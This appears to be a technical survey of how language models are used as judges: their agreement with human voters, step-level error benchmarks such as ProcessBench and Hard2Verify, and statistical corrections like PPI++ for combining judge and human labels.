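People often use a judge to find out which solver is better overall, and for that purpose mistakes on single items matter less if they cancel out. Suppose a judge picks the voters' preferred answer with probability j, whichever solver wrote it. If the solver's true win rate is p, the judge will report

1/2 + (2j − 1)(p − 1/2).

When a judge is right on 60% of items (j = 0.6), a solver that wins 70% of votes gets a reported win rate of 54%, and one that wins 60% gets 52%. The judge still ranks the two solvers correctly, but the gap between them shrinks to a fifth of its size, so detecting it takes about 25 times as many comparisons.

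A judge can also agree with voters on most items and still rank two solvers in the wrong order. Suppose solver A beats solver B in 52% of votes, and a judge matches the voters on 95% of items. If all the judge's mistakes favour B, its verdicts will give A a win rate of only 47%. One-sided errors like these may have affected the 2023 judges. Claude gave its own answers a win rate about 25% higher than people did, and GPT-4 gave its own about 10% higher, though Zheng and colleagues had too little data to establish that the judges favoured their own answers.

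Salinas and colleagues measured agreement and *Spearman correlation* for Qwen2.5 judges of different sizes. The agreement figures in their table include ties. Spearman correlation compares the judge's ranking of 26 solvers with Chatbot Arena's. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Each figure is based on 6,500 verdicts.

| Judge's parameters | Agreement with voters on single items | Spearman correlation with Arena's ranking |
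|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 36% | 0.09 |
| 1.5 billion | 37% | 0.33 |
| 3 billion | 42% | 0.82 |
| 7 billion | 45% | 0.83 |
| 32 billion | 48% | 0.90 |
| 72 billion | 50% | 0.88 |

The judge with 3 billion parameters disagreed with voters on most items but ranked the solvers quite well. Among the larger judges, the agreement rate was more sensitive than the rank correlation. It distinguished the two largest judges because each rate had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points. Their rank correlations, 0.90 and 0.88, had standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.07, far too large to tell them apart. Each correlation is based on only 26 solvers, regardless of how many verdicts are used to rank them.

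Salinas and colleagues therefore used agreement on single items to tune their judges. They searched 4,480 configurations, which differed in the model, the prompt, the randomness of the output and whether the judge saw the answers in both orders. They estimate that the search cost about $2,000, and that scoring every configuration by its ranking of solvers would have cost about $2 million.

Kappa and rank correlation can order judges differently. On the recent Arena votes, Lushtaku and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-122B had a higher kappa than the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B (0.15 against 0.12) but a lower rank correlation (0.69 against 0.75). The difference in correlation could easily be due to chance, since there were only 20 solvers to rank and the 95% confidence interval for the larger model's correlation ran from 0.29 to 0.92.

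They also used their default judge to estimate the solvers' Arena scores, and these estimates differed from those based on human votes by 54 points on average. An error of that size would make one of two equally good solvers appear likely to win 58% of the votes, which is enough to reorder models that are close together on the leaderboard.

### The choice of comparison model

To save money, many benchmarks compare every solver with one fixed model, called an *anchor*, instead of comparing all possible pairs. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of anchor matters by using each of 22 solvers in turn as the anchor on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, a benchmark built partly from Chatbot Arena queries.

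One study used DeepSeek-V3 to rank models by comparing their answers with those of a fixed "anchor" model, then compared the rankings with Chatbot Arena's. It measured agreement with *Kendall's tau*, the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With the same judge and prompts, tau was 0.581 when the anchor was Qwen3 32B but only 0.324 when it was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model in the set. With Qwen3 32B as the anchor, the judge's ranking put 79% of pairs in the same order as human voters did, compared with 66% with o3.

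A strong anchor does badly because it wins too often. On about 500 of the 750 prompts, the judge preferred o3's answer to every other solver's, so those prompts provide no evidence about which of the other solvers is better. Very weak anchors have the opposite problem, because nearly every solver beats them.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two solvers if the judge reaches different verdicts when it compares each solver with the anchor. On average, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3-mini, the most informative anchor. A researcher needs 617 informative prompts to reliably detect that one solver does better than another on 55% of them. That means 1,372 prompts in total with o3 or 1,012 with o3-mini, both more than the benchmark has.

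A very strong anchor such as o3 could therefore raise a judge's agreement with voters on single items while making its ranking of the solvers worse. Judges and voters agree most often when one answer is much better, so comparisons with o3 should produce high agreement. But these comparisons are the least useful for ranking the remaining solvers.

Besides the anchor, a difference in prompts may contribute to the low correlations. Arena's leaderboard covers whatever visitors ask, while Arena-Hard contains mostly difficult technical questions and some creative writing. Voters could rank the solvers differently on the two sets of prompts, in which case even a perfect judge's ranking on Arena-Hard would differ from the leaderboard.

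### Judges used in training

Judges also help train solvers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a *reward model*, a judge trained to score single answers, rates a solver's output, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The best test of a reward model is to train a solver with it and see how good the solver becomes, but this is too expensive for every candidate.

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) studied which less expensive tests of a reward model predict how well a language model performs after being trained with it. They scored reward models on a large set of human preferences and on a set of answers whose correctness a program can check, using 12 metrics in 12 domains. They then used reward models in the full training process and put the resulting language models on a crowdsourced voting platform. They took the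 votes as ground truth for deciding which metrics were useful. They published the tests as Preference Proxy Evaluations, which they describe as the first reward model benchmark explicitly linked to human preferences after training.

This approach treats agreement with voters as a possible predictor of success that has to be tested. It is probably an imperfect one, because training pushes the solver towards whatever the reward model scores highly. A type of bad answer that is rare in the test set can then become common if the reward model overrates it. The reward model also has to compare answers from a single solver during training. Feng and colleagues designed their hard test to imitate this, and judges were much less consistent on it.

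Frick and colleagues still rely on votes for the final result, so a reward model can do well if the language model trained with it learns to please voters. Their correctness tests provide a partial check on this. *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduces another benchmark, reports how 17 reward models scored on both parts of Preference Proxy Evaluations. The correlation between preference and correctness scores was 0.93, so reward models that predict votes well also tend to recognise correct answers. But a high correlation across 17 models of varying quality doesn't mean that the same model would score highest on both tests among a few good candidates.

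### Expert preferences between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) measures how well model judges predict which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Even experts find it hard to agree on these comparisons.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

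The initial preferences were almost useless as labels, because other researchers agreed with them only 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after discussing the proposals. Baig and colleagues kept only these preferences, and only when the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the labeller would agree with these labels 77% of the time.

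Claude Fable 5 did best, scoring 60% at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest. No other model was clearly better than chance. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so even Fable 5's best result is only narrowly distinguishable from chance.

Baig and colleagues identified two causes of the low scores. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probability of preferring one of them by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they, like the researchers, were instructed not to. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

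Keeping only confident preferences raises agreement, much as dropping ties did in 2023. But Baig and colleagues selected items by the researchers' confidence, so every judge is tested on the same 92 pairs and can't improve its score by avoiding the difficult ones. The 77% is the estimated score of an individual researcher, not a noise ceiling, so a judge that predicted the consensus of many researchers could exceed it.

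A commenter on the *TASTE* post on LessWrong, an online forum, doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes for their initial ratings of 15 proposals, an average of six minutes each.

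## How step-level error benchmarks are built and how judges score on them

Annotators can judge steps in a mathematical solution more reliably than they can judge research proposals. The best-known early collection of step labels is PRM800K, which Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released in 2023. PRM800K contains 75,000 solutions and 800,000 labelled steps, according to *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026). One language model wrote all the solutions, using competition problems from the MATH dataset, and people marked each step as right, neutral or wrong.

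Developers mostly use PRM800K to train process reward models, and it works less well as a test. Zheng and colleagues, who built ProcessBench, counted only 90 complete solutions in PRM800K's test data that suit the first-error task. Other solutions stop at the first wrong step, so a judge could find the error by naming the last step. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, lists several first-error tests that predate ProcessBench, but the mathematical ones use easier problems.

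### Building ProcessBench

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four public datasets. GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accounts for 400. MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which all include competition problems, account for 1,000 each. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. Zheng and colleagues did not use the weakest of them for the two hardest sets.

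In each set, half of the solutions reach the right final answer and half do not. Zheng and colleagues chose this balance after having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compare the solvers' answers with the reference answers, so the split doesn't measure how often these solvers succeed.

Solvers also divide their text in different ways. One small Qwen model, asked for a focus of an ellipse, wrote short fragments, some little more than a formula. Other solutions put several deductions in one long paragraph. Zheng and colleagues removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones so that each paragraph held one complete step. The model changed the wording of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the researchers dropped any whose final answer changed. After this, the average flawed solution has about five steps in GSM8K and nine in OlympiadBench. The splitting affects the test's difficulty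 because longer steps leave a judge fewer to choose from.

The doctoral-level annotators had to pass an exam and complete a tutorial. Three of them read each solution alongside the reference solution and identified the first wrong step or reported that there was none. If they disagreed, a fourth annotator and, if needed, a fifth read it until three had given the same answer. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions that never got three matching answers, about 30% overall.

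They also discarded the solutions, under 1%, in which the annotators found no error although the final answer didn't match the reference. In each case, either the annotators must have missed a wrong step or the reference answer must be wrong. Most of these solutions came from the two hardest sets. Discarding them removes a visible contradiction, but the annotators presumably also missed errors in some solutions with correct final answers, where there was no mismatch to reveal the mistake.

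### Why only the first error has a label

Steps after the first error are hard to label. In the cosine problem described earlier, the solver uses a false identity in the paragraph numbered 2, then applies a true one, cos(−θ) = cos θ, to get cos 28°. That last step is valid in itself but continues from a wrong value. ProcessBench annotators never had to decide whether to mark it right or wrong.

QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, found the error by substituting 30° for θ. If cos θ = cos(180° − θ) were true, cos 30° and cos 150° would be equal, but they are √3/2 and −√3/2. The model returned 2 and got full credit. If it had returned 3, it would have received no credit, the same as a judge that reported no error.

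When a benchmark stops at the first error, a judge gets no credit for finding a second, unrelated mistake later in the solution. Many first errors come early, often within the first four steps in GSM8K and MATH, so much of a solution may go untested.

### The score

Two accuracies go into the score. The first, a, is the share of flawed solutions in which the judge names exactly the right step. The second, b, is the share of sound solutions in which it reports no error. ProcessBench combines them with the harmonic mean,

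F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A judge that is right on 60% of flawed solutions and 90% of sound ones scores 72%, the harmonic mean of the two (2 × 0.6 × 0.9 / 1.5). The ordinary average would be 75%. The gap is much larger for a judge that never reports an error, which gets 0% on flawed solutions and 100% on sound ones. Its ordinary average is 50%, but its harmonic mean is 0.

Real judges fail in both directions, as these results on the GSM8K problems show.

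| Judge | Flawed solutions | Sound solutions | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.7% | 100% | 14.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.5% | 7.8% | 13.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 72.5% | 96.9% | 82.9 |
| o1-mini | 88.9% | 97.9% | 93.2 |

The Qwen model accepted almost everything and Llama-3-8B found fault with almost everything, yet their scores are nearly the same, so anyone choosing a judge needs to see both accuracies. A tutor checking homework may want to avoid false alarms, while someone checking a proof before building on it would rather put up with them than miss an error.

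Elsewhere in machine learning, "F1" usually means the harmonic mean of precision (the share of reported errors that are real) and recall (the share of real errors reported). *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "balanced F1" for the ProcessBench version to avoid confusion. ProcessBench's headline score is the unweighted average of its four sets' F1 scores, so the 400 GSM8K solutions count as much as the 1,000 from Omni-MATH.

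### Wrong steps behind right answers

Many of the ProcessBench solutions that reach the right final answer contain a wrong step.

| Dataset | Solutions with the right answer | Those with a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

A test that checks only final answers gives full credit to all 521 of these flawed solutions. If a solver gets the right answer to 60% of problems as hard as those in Omni-MATH, and its hidden errors are as common as in this sample, only about 29% of its solutions are sound from start to finish. Training that rewards every right final answer also rewards some solutions that contain bad reasoning.

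The damage to rankings may be smaller. Zheng and colleagues found that no solver had a notably higher rate of hidden errors than the others, and that the rate rose with difficulty for all of them. If every solver's score is inflated by a similar amount, the ranking stays roughly the same. It could change if one developer trained a solver to produce right answers by guesswork.

These percentages cover open models from 2024 and don't measure how serious the errors are. A missing justification and a false theorem both count as errors, and the annotators didn't record which kind they found. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check another sample, made up of solutions that reached the right answer, all from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Hidden errors again became more common as the problems got harder.

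### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In the original tests, the process reward models that other groups had released scored between 26.6 and 42.1. Zheng and colleagues trained their own on PRM800K's human labels, and it scored 56.5. General models prompted as critics did better. GPT-4o scored 61.9, QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5 and OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini 87.9. QwQ's score comes from a majority vote over eight attempts. With one attempt, always choosing the most likely next word, it averaged 49.

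The weak reward models had mostly learned from machine-made labels. In one common method, *Monte Carlo estimation*, a solver finishes a solution several times from a given step, and the step is labelled correct if any attempt reaches the right answer. This measures whether the solver can still succeed, so a wrong step can be labelled correct. The solver may recover from the error, or reach the right answer through the kind of flawed reasoning that the annotators found in ProcessBench.

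| Judge | Type | Year of test | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model | 2024 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Critic model | 2024 | 61.9 |
| o1-mini | Critic model | 2024 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 2025 | 78.3 |
| GPRM-14B | Process reward model | 2026 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | Critic model | 2026 | 80.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Critic model | 2026 | 81.0 |
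| Gemini-3.8-flash | Critic model | 2026 | 84.4 |

The three critic scores from 2026 come from *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which let the models reason at length before answering. With long reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5's score fell to 72.7, while Gemini-3.8-flash's fell by only one point.

Earlier reward models judge a step from the text before it. GPRM (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) also reads the steps that follow and its own verdicts on previous steps. Solvers sometimes try an idea, find that it fails and abandon it, and a judge that can't read the later steps may mark the abandoned attempt as the first error. In the researchers' own analysis, including the later steps cut the share of errors placed at the wrong step from 37.6% to 15.7%. They report a gain of 5.4 points over strong baselines on ProcessBench. However, the best earlier reward model in their comparison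 scored only 1.5 points below GPRM, and they left out Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, which scored higher than GPRM.

ProcessBench still separates weak judges from good ones, but its ranking of the strongest judges is hard to believe. The small 2024 model o1-mini still scores almost eight points higher than GPT-5.5. Sampling error cannot explain this gap, since with 3,400 items chance should move a score in this range by only about one point either way.

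Differences in prompts could account for part of the gap. On Hard2Verify, Pandit and colleagues raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-error score from 52.5 to 62.8 by prompting it to label every step instead of naming the first wrong one. Newer judges may also object to steps that the annotators accepted. In the LSR-Ben tests, which use science and logic problems, GPT-5.5 flagged a step before the labelled one in 42% of flawed solutions. Each of these flags counts as a mistake by GPT-5.5, but some may point to real errors that the annotators overlooked. Neither the LSR-Ben nor the GPRM tests cover the strongest models of late 2026. On present evidence, a score above 80 identifies a competent judge, but a lead of a few points at that level is a poor reason to prefer one judge to another.

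### Later benchmarks

*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests judges on particular kinds of error. A language model inserted mistakes of chosen types into correct solutions from PRM800K, and people then checked the results, giving 6,216 solutions with a label on every step. The error types fall into three groups, called simplicity, soundness and sensitivity. They include redundant steps and circular arguments, which can leave the final answer unchanged.

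PRMBench scores are not comparable with ProcessBench scores. PRMBench takes the ordinary average of two F1 scores, one for flawed steps and one for correct steps (Pisano and Navigli, 2026, *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*). If three quarters of the steps were correct, a judge that never reported an error would get 0 on the first and about 86 on the second. Its PRMBench score would be about 43, while its ProcessBench score would be 0.

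The two benchmarks also rank judges differently. o1-mini beats GPRM-14B by 12 points on ProcessBench but loses to it by 6 on PRMBench. GPRM's training may help explain this. Zhang and colleagues trained it first on solutions with errors they had inserted, then on difficult examples from PRM800K. PRMBench consists of PRM800K solutions with inserted errors, so it resembles GPRM's training data, while errors that solvers make on their own could look quite different.

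Hard2Verify instead used natural errors by the strongest solvers then available. Pandit and colleagues collected 80 problems from recent competitions, such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions. About 78.5% of the tasks are open-ended, often proofs, compared with about 10% in ProcessBench, so a judge usually has no final answer to check and has to read the argument. Human experts with access to the official solutions labelled all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions and marked 42% of the steps wrong.

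Scores were much lower than on ProcessBench. On the same first-error task, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 to 37.3 and Llama-3.3-70B from 58.0 to 2.5. GPT-5 scored highest, at 69.7. The weaker judges failed mainly by accepting nearly every step. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input. The annotators caught this, but an otherwise fairly strong open judge from ByteDance accepted the step.

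Solutions in Hard2Verify have about nine steps on average, so on the first-error task, a judge that reported no error half the time and otherwise picked a step at random would score only about 10. The Qwen model's 37.3 is poor, but well above chance. Pandit and colleagues describe scores under 50 as worse than random guessing, but that comparison suits a yes-or-no question better than this task.

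Sun and colleagues' LSR-Ben applies the first-error task to subjects other than mathematics. Its 3,595 solutions, from 15 solvers, cover four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. Three people with bachelor's degrees labelled each solution, and those who disagreed read each other's reasons before deciding whether to change their labels. Gemini-3.8-flash scored 84.4 on ProcessBench but 64.4 on LSR-Ben, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B dropped from 78.3 to 37.4. Skill at finding errors in mathematics carries over only partly to other fields, and less for reward models than for general ones.

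AgentProcessBench tests judges on *agents*, models that act through tools such as search engines and command lines. Fan and colleagues collected 1,000 runs by five models, totalling 8,509 steps, and annotators marked each step as helpful, neutral or harmful. Neutral steps include following a valid link to a page that turns out to be missing, which makes no progress but isn't a mistake. Judges have the most trouble recognising neutral steps, and often mark them as helpful.

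The annotators could see labels suggested by three language models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which Fan and colleagues later tested as judges. This could give those two an advantage, though Gemini-3-Flash-Preview still did best. It labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but got the first error right in only 65.8% of runs. The second figure is plain accuracy, so a judge that never reports a harmful step still gets credit for every run without one.

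*AudioProcessBench* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,872 chains of reasoning about audio recordings, written by six models that accept sound as input. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, first labelled every step. People then checked a sample of 200 chains on which the two models agreed completely. When the models disagreed, two people labelled the whole chain, and a third settled any disputes. The most common error was about whether a sound was present.

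Gemini-3-Flash scored highest of the 11 judges in this test, but it comes from the same family as Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the two labelling models. It may well be the most capable judge, but the labels can't show whether it also shares Gemini 3.1 Pro's mistakes. If both labelling models misheard a recording in the same way, a judge that heard it correctly would be marked wrong unless the chain was among the 200 that people checked.

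Benchmarks that label every step need a rule for what follows a mistake, and they have chosen different ones.

| Benchmark | What the judge checks | Items | Source of the labels | Steps after the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | Mathematics solutions | 3,400 | People | No label |
| PRMBench | Correct solutions with inserted errors | 6,216 | A model, checked by people | A label for each step |
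| Hard2Verify | Solutions to olympiad problems | 200 | People | Wrong if derived from the error |
| LSR-Ben | Science and logic solutions | 3,595 | People | No label |
| AgentProcessBench | Agents' actions | 1,000 | People who saw three models' labels | Harmful if they depend on the error, until the agent corrects it |
| AudioProcessBench | Reasoning about recordings | 3,872 | Two models, with human review | Wrong if they adopt or reinforce the error |

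Under Hard2Verify's rule, the paragraph about cos 28° in the cosine solution would be wrong because it follows from the false identity. A judge that marked it correct under a more lenient rule would lose points without having made a mathematical error.

### Choosing among a solver's answers

Developers often want a judge to pick the best of several answers from one solver, a method called *best-of-N*. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues, from the same Qwen team at Alibaba that built ProcessBench, tested whether judges that are good at finding errors are also good at picking answers.

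Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote eight answers to each problem in seven test sets. A process reward model scored every step, and the answer with the highest product of step scores was selected. Choosing the most common final answer, without a judge, gave 66.2% accuracy. At least one of the eight answers was right on 74.7% of problems, so no selection method could exceed that accuracy.

| Judge | Training labels | ProcessBench | Best of eight |
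|---|---|---|---|
| 7B reward model | Monte Carlo, 440,000 samples from another group | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| 7B reward model | Monte Carlo, 860,000 samples | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| 7B reward model | A language model's verdicts, 860,000 samples | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| 7B reward model | Human labels from PRM800K, 264,000 samples | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Monte Carlo and model verdicts, where they agree | 73.5 | 67.6% |
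| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo and model verdicts, where they agree | 78.3 | 69.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | Scores whole answers, not steps | 38.9 | 68.9% |

The first four judges start from the same model and differ in their training data. The one trained on human labels is the best of the four at finding errors, though it had the fewest training samples. ProcessBench scores almost double from the first row to the fourth, but accuracy at picking answers varies by at most 1.6 points, and all four pick answers less accurately than the majority vote. Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B is half as good at finding errors as the other 72-billion-parameter model in its family, and almost as good at picking answers.

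Zhang and colleagues tested eleven process reward models on both finding errors and selecting responses. From their figures, the correlation between the two scores is 0.84, but it drops to 0.33 without Qwen's two new models. A large improvement in finding errors may therefore come with better selection, but differences among mediocre judges predict little about it. Even the large improvement is hard to interpret, because the best new model is about ten times the size of most of the others.

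The weak link between the two tests makes sense because best-of-N counts only final answers. If two candidates reach the right answer but one has a flawed step, choosing the sound one doesn't improve the judge's score. If a candidate's answer is wrong, the judge only has to rate it below a right one, without locating the error. A judge that marks down a right answer for faulty reasoning can even lose accuracy if it prefers a tidier solution with a wrong answer.

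Many reward models seem to have adapted to this. Four of those tested gave their lowest step score to the final step in over 40% of answers, which suggests that they were mostly judging the final answer. Zhang and colleagues also reported results for the 521 ProcessBench solutions with hidden errors. Their figures, pooled over all four datasets, imply that Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, a widely used Monte Carlo model, located 14% of these errors, compared with 33% for the model trained on human labels and 66% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B.

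Qwen's models lead this comparison on both measures. Qwen released them in the same announcement as ProcessBench and trained them on solutions from Qwen models, which also wrote many of the solutions in the benchmark. That may have helped them, and their steep fall on Hard2Verify and LSR-Ben is consistent with this. To build the training data, Zhang and colleagues kept a machine-labelled solution only if Monte Carlo estimation and a language model placed the error at the same step. In a trial, this filter discarded about 60% of the data, yet the ProcessBench score was no worse than with the language model's labels alone. The resulting reward models beat the one trained on human labels by at least 17 points, though they were trained on more data. Human labels may matter more for testing these judges than for training them.

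Evidence from outside mathematics is also mixed. Fan and colleagues had judges choose among eight attempts at each question from GAIA, a test of web research. Adding step labels to a judge's overall verdict raised accuracy from 56.6% to 64.2% with DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode, and from 56.6% to 58.5% with Gemini-3-Flash-Preview. These percentages are consistent with a test of 53 questions, so the gains would be four questions for DeepSeek and one for Gemini. Gemini gained less even though it had labelled the steps of GAIA runs more accurately than DeepSeek (73.8% against 60.2%).

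Zhao and colleagues found similar reversals with audio. Gemma-4-E4B was much better than Phi-4-Multimodal at judging steps (44.7 against 31.0) but slightly worse at choosing answers (51.9% against 53.3%). A developer who wants a judge to pick answers should therefore test it on that task. The first-error score is the relevant one for a teacher, a proof checker or anyone else who needs to know where an argument fails.

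### The cost of step labels

Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of solutions, so their annotators must have read around 4,860 to end up with 3,400. Three readers per solution would make at least 14,600 expert readings, but the true number is higher because disputed solutions needed a fourth or fifth reader. Based on how many readers each needed, the kept solutions took about 11,900 readings. The discarded ones took up to five each, which brings the total to around 19,000, or between five and six expert readings for every usable label.

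ProcessBench does not report its annotation cost, but LSR-Ben gives a rough idea of what such labels cost. Sun and colleagues paid $2 per reading, after a pilot in which each reading took about ten minutes. They discarded about 15% of solutions, so 3,595 usable labels required roughly 12,700 readings, which cost about $25,000 and took about 2,100 hours. These totals exclude the discussions between annotators who disagreed, and the wage of $12 an hour would be too low to hire many doctoral mathematicians.

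Harder material costs far more to label. Hard2Verify took over 500 hours of human work for 200 solutions, or about two and a half hours per solution and 16 minutes per step. At the hourly rate that MT-Bench's voters earned, one fully labelled Hard2Verify solution would cost almost $90, compared with about a dollar for an MT-Bench question.

Hard2Verify's 200 solutions are also too few to distinguish between judges with similar scores. A first-error score near 70 has a margin of error of at least six points in either direction. Halving that margin would take four times as many solutions, or about 2,000 hours of expert work at the same pace.

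## Statistical theory of combining a few human labels with many judge labels

A team with a small annotation budget can run a judge on everything a solver writes and have people label a small random sample. The items with both kinds of label form the *calibration set*. They show how the judge errs, and several statistical formulas use them to correct the judge's verdicts on the remaining items.

The goal is to estimate an average over all items. For votes, this is usually a solver's win rate among people, and for step labels it may be the share of solutions that contain a wrong step. Both cases use the same mathematics. Let Y be 1 if the voter prefers solver A (or the annotator finds an error) and 0 otherwise, let Ŷ be the judge's verdict on the same item, and let θ be the average of Y over all items.

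In an invented example, solver A beats solver B in 55% of votes. A team has 1,000 comparisons and collects human votes on a random 100, so the other 900 have only a judge's verdict. The judge agrees with the voter 70% of the time, whether the voter chose A or B. That rate is close to GPT-5.2's 68% on the 55k release.

### The bias of the raw judge average

The simplest approach is to report how often the judge picks A. In the example, it correctly picks A in 70% of the 55% of comparisons that A won, which is 38.5% of the total. It wrongly picks A in 30% of the 45% that B won, which adds 13.5%. The judge therefore reports a win rate of 52%. In general it reports

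p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀),

where q₁ is the chance that the judge picks A when the voter did, and q₀ is the chance that it picks B when the voter did.

More verdicts narrow the confidence interval but do not remove the bias. With 900 verdicts, the 95% confidence interval around 52% runs from 48.7% to 55.3%, which just includes the true 55%. With 9,000, it runs from 51% to 53%, which excludes the true value.

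*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains that the direction of the bias depends on the true win rate, θ. The raw average is too high when θ is below (1 − q₀)/(2 − q₀ − q₁) and too low when θ is above it. A judge that errs equally often on both sides pulls every win rate towards 50%. If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7, the bias changes sign at 75%, so the raw average is too high for every solver whose true win rate is below that. In simulations with these values, the usual confidence intervals around the raw average almost never contained the true win rate unless it was close to 75%.

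### Three corrections

The standard corrections all fit one formula:

estimate = Ȳ + λ(p̂ − p̂c).

Here Ȳ is the average human label in the calibration set, p̂c is the judge's average on the same items, and p̂ is its average on the judge-only items. The bracket uses the judge's labels to measure chance differences between the two sets. If the judge favours A more often on the 100 labelled comparisons than on the other 900, those 100 probably favour A more than a typical sample would, and the estimate should come down. With a random calibration set, the bracket averages zero, so for any fixed λ the estimate is right on average, however bad the judge is. The corrections differ in the weight λ they give the bracket.

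*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos, now Arena's chief executive, and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets λ to 1. This amounts to taking the raw judge average and subtracting the judge's average error in the calibration set. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its variance as

p(1 − p)/n + [d − (θ − p)²]/m,

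where n is the number of judge-only items, m is the number of human labels, and d is the share of items on which judge and voter differ. In the example this comes to 0.2496/900 + 0.2991/100, or 0.00327, and the standard error is its square root, 0.057. The 100 human votes alone have a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45/100), or 0.050. So plain PPI makes the estimate worse, because it gives full weight to a judge that is wrong too often. With these sample sizes, the judge would have to match about 78% of votes just to break even.

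The tuned version, *PPI++*, chooses the λ that makes the variance smallest:

λ = n/(n + m) × Cov(Y, Ŷ)/Var(Ŷ).

If a judge guesses at random, its labels have no covariance with the human votes, so λ is 0 and the estimate is just the human average. In the example, λ is 0.36 and the standard error falls to 0.046. In theory, PPI++ is never worse than using human labels alone, but this guarantee is for large samples. In practice, a team has to estimate λ from the calibration set, and that estimate can be wrong.

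The *Rogan–Gladen correction* is much older. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the bias equation for θ, using the calibration set to estimate q₁ and q₀:

θ̂ = (p̂ + q̂₀ − 1)/(q̂₀ + q̂₁ − 1).

The denominator is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. As *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* notes, the method assumes that the judge does better than chance. This formula is equivalent to the general one with λ = 1/J. In the example, J is 0.4, so chance fluctuations in the judge's averages are multiplied by λ = 2.5. The standard error is 0.122.

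Suppose voters choose A in 58 of the 100 labelled comparisons, and the judge picks A in 56 of those and in 52% of the other 900. The human votes alone give A a win rate of 58%. Plain PPI subtracts the full four-point difference between the judge's two rates and gives 54%, while PPI++ subtracts about a third of it and gives 56.6%. With J estimated at 0.39, Rogan–Gladen subtracts ten points and gives 48%, which puts A behind.

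The table converts each standard error into the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge. The last two columns repeat the calculation for a judge that is right 90% of the time.

| Method | λ (70% judge) | Standard error (70% judge) | Equivalent human labels | Standard error (90% judge) | Equivalent human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.050 | 100 | 0.050 | 100 |
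| PPI | 1 | 0.057 | 76 | 0.036 | 194 |
| PPI++ | 0.36 | 0.046 | 117 | 0.032 | 235 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.5 | 0.122 | 17 | 0.043 | 135 |

With PPI++, the 70% judge's 900 verdicts are worth about 17 extra human labels, and the 90% judge's are worth about 135. Using Rogan–Gladen with the 70% judge would give a worse estimate than ignoring the judge and using 80 fewer human labels.

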